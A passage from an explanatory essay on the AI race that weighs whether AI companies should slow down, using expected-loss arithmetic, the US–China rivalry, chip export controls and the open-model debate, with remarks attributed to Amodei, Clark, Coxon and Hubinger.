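But if a catastrophe means a loss of 200 units, each company should slow down even if the other doesn't. Slowing down lowers the risk by 4 percentage points, which now reduces the company's expected loss by 8 units, more than the 5 it loses by falling behind. This partly supports an objection by Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, who wrote of the people signing the July letter, "It is their company. They could just stop." Executives who think AI might kill everyone therefore need a reason not to slow down on their own.

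Amodei argues that if Anthropic stopped, other companies would quickly take its place and the risk would hardly fall. If slowing down cut the risk by only half a point, a catastrophe would have to do more than 1,000 units of harm to justify it. Amodei may be right about the other companies, but every company in a race would like to believe the same thing. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead.

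This race differs from the one for the atomic bomb because the rival is competing. Chinese companies are developing advanced AI, whereas the German army gave up on a bomb in 1942 and only small-scale research continued. American officials could still overestimate how close China is, or how much they would gain by winning. Hubinger says Anthropic doesn't know how to control a superintelligence. If nobody else does either, building one before China does wouldn't protect Americans from it.

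Amodei uses the fear of China to argue for going a little slower. He wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, which he thinks would give democracies a lead of a few years at most, and to spend some of that time making AI safer. But a measure that one country considers defensive can look like an attack to its rival. China might respond by putting even more effort into AI, which would shorten the lead. AI companies might also spend the extra time on better products unless a law stopped them.

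Both sides appeal to hope as well as fear. Clark hopes people can tame AI and live with it, and Coxon hopes for international cooperation. The administration hopes American innovation will win the race. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who favour letting anyone download and run powerful models, fear that a few gatekeepers will otherwise control AI. Amodei fears that dangerous abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. To choose between these views, a minister needs to know how likely each danger is and whether reducing one would increase the other, rather than who is fearful and who is hopeful.

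She could also ask whether people apply the same fear to themselves. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The journalist Derek Thompson asked Clark why private companies should then build AI at all, since American law doesn't let them build nuclear weapons. Clark answered that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that people have to work out how to govern such factories. His comparison describes the problem fairly, but it applies to American factories as much as to Chinese ones. In January Amodei wanted to deny China the chips it needed but asked for only limited rules in the United States.
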